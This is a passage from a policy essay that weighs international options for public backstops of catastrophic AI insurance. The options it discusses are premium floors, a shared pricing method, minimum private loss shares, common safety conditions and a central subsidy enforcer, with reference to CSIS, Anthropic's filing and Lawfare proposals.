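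An agreement would also be easier to reach early, because AI developers do not yet have cheap state cover to defend, the way American airlines did. Developers also have trouble denying the problem, since Anthropic warned in its own filing that catastrophic losses could exceed what insurers have the capacity or expertise to cover, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). If the right premium is near $120 million, large developers could pay it easily, and governments might accept a rule that costs their companies so little.

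### The best case against a floor

That low cost is also an argument against the floor. If $120 million would not persuade a large developer to move, governments have little reason to compete over it, and a minimum would solve a problem that barely exists. Governments that wanted to attract developers could still compete through tax policy, electricity, liability law and public contracts.

A minimum premium could also do harm. Developers could present it as proof that they had paid for the risk, even if negotiators had set it at a tenth of the right level. The mistake could last until the first catastrophe, because a long run of years without one would look much the same at either price.

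Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law experts cited by CSIS, doubt that a backstop will be necessary. They argue that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialised market to develop, as it did for cyberattacks. Their argument is plausible for ordinary claims but less convincing for a $100 billion loss, since the specialised AI policies that CSIS found pay at most $50 million per customer.

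A developer that expects the state to pay may take more risk long before anyone makes a claim. CSIS overlooks this when it replies that an unused backstop would cost nothing if the optimists are right.

The case against a rule that fixes only the premium seems stronger. The main argument for international action is that a developer in one country could harm other countries, and governments can address that harm without agreeing on a price.

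### A shared pricing method

States could agree on how to calculate a premium and publish their assumptions, but leave each government free to choose what it charges. The OECD already offers a public calculator for borrowers in rich countries. Users of an AI version would enter the limits of the cover, the chance of a loss and the allowance for costs.

The method would be more informative if each state had to rate every leading developer, including foreign ones. Suppose a home government puts its developer's odds at 1 in 10,000, while three other governments put them at 1 in 500, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. The middle foreign estimate implies a premium of $120 million, ten times the home government's $12 million. The home government could still charge the lower price, but it would have to explain the gap to its legislature and its rivals.

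Foreign governments might exaggerate the danger in order to burden a competitor. Using the middle estimate limits any one government's influence, but it doesn't help if most of them exaggerate. Classified evidence would also cause problems here.

### A minimum private share of the loss

States could instead require developers and their insurers to bear a minimum amount before public money is available. CSIS describes one possible structure in which private cover would pay about the first $500 million, an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars would pay next, and the state would pay only above that.

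Negotiators could adopt this rule without agreeing on the odds of a catastrophe. Other governments could also check compliance more easily, because they can verify that $20 billion is in a trust account but not that a risk is 1 in 1,000. Developers would have to find much of the money themselves. OpenAI's insurance, for example, reportedly covers up to about $300 million, less than even the first layer.

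The shared fund would give developers a reason to watch each other. A proposal published by Lawfare would go further by making leading developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them cannot pay for. It is modelled on the associations through which American insurers cover a failed competitor's obligations. But a disaster could damage confidence in the whole industry and leave the surviving companies short of money just when they had to pay.

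A private share is also a weaker incentive than it looks. If disasters large enough to reach the state's layer had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, a developer that had to bear the first $20 billion would lose an average of $20 million a year from them, a sixth of the $120 million premium. But the developer would also pay for smaller, more frequent disasters, and its expected losses would fall when it became safer, even if no official noticed. Small companies might be unable to raise the money for their share, so the rule could protect the largest developers from competition.

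### Common safety conditions

Governments could agree to require the same precautions from any developer whose failure they might have to pay for, such as security against model theft, outside testing and reporting of near misses. Unlike a minimum premium, these rules can apply to a developer with only an implied guarantee, because they do not depend on an insurance policy or a price.

They may also address a more important form of competition. Anthropic warned in its filing that added safety testing could affect its competitive position, EconoTimes reports. A developer that fears losing customers by testing longer has more to gain from a common standard than from a common premium worth 0.18% of its revenue.

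Someone would have to check compliance. Connecticut plans to license up to five independent organisations from July 2027 to verify AI systems against outcomes that the state sets. CSIS supports this approach and argues that licensing and conflict-of-interest rules would answer Weil's objection to letting developers choose their auditors. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, sponsored the CSIS paper. An international version would be harder because foreign inspectors would want access to some of the world's most closely guarded software.

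### A central enforcer

A body with the European Commission's powers over state aid could deal with every kind of subsidy described above, including the expectation of a rescue. It could also overrule a government that rated its own developer too favorably.

The EU could act under its existing powers if a member state gave a European developer free cover. It has no such authority over the United States or China, and neither is likely to let an international body rule on its support for an industry it considers vital to its security. WTO panels are the nearest substitute, but the WTO's subsidy agreement covers only goods.
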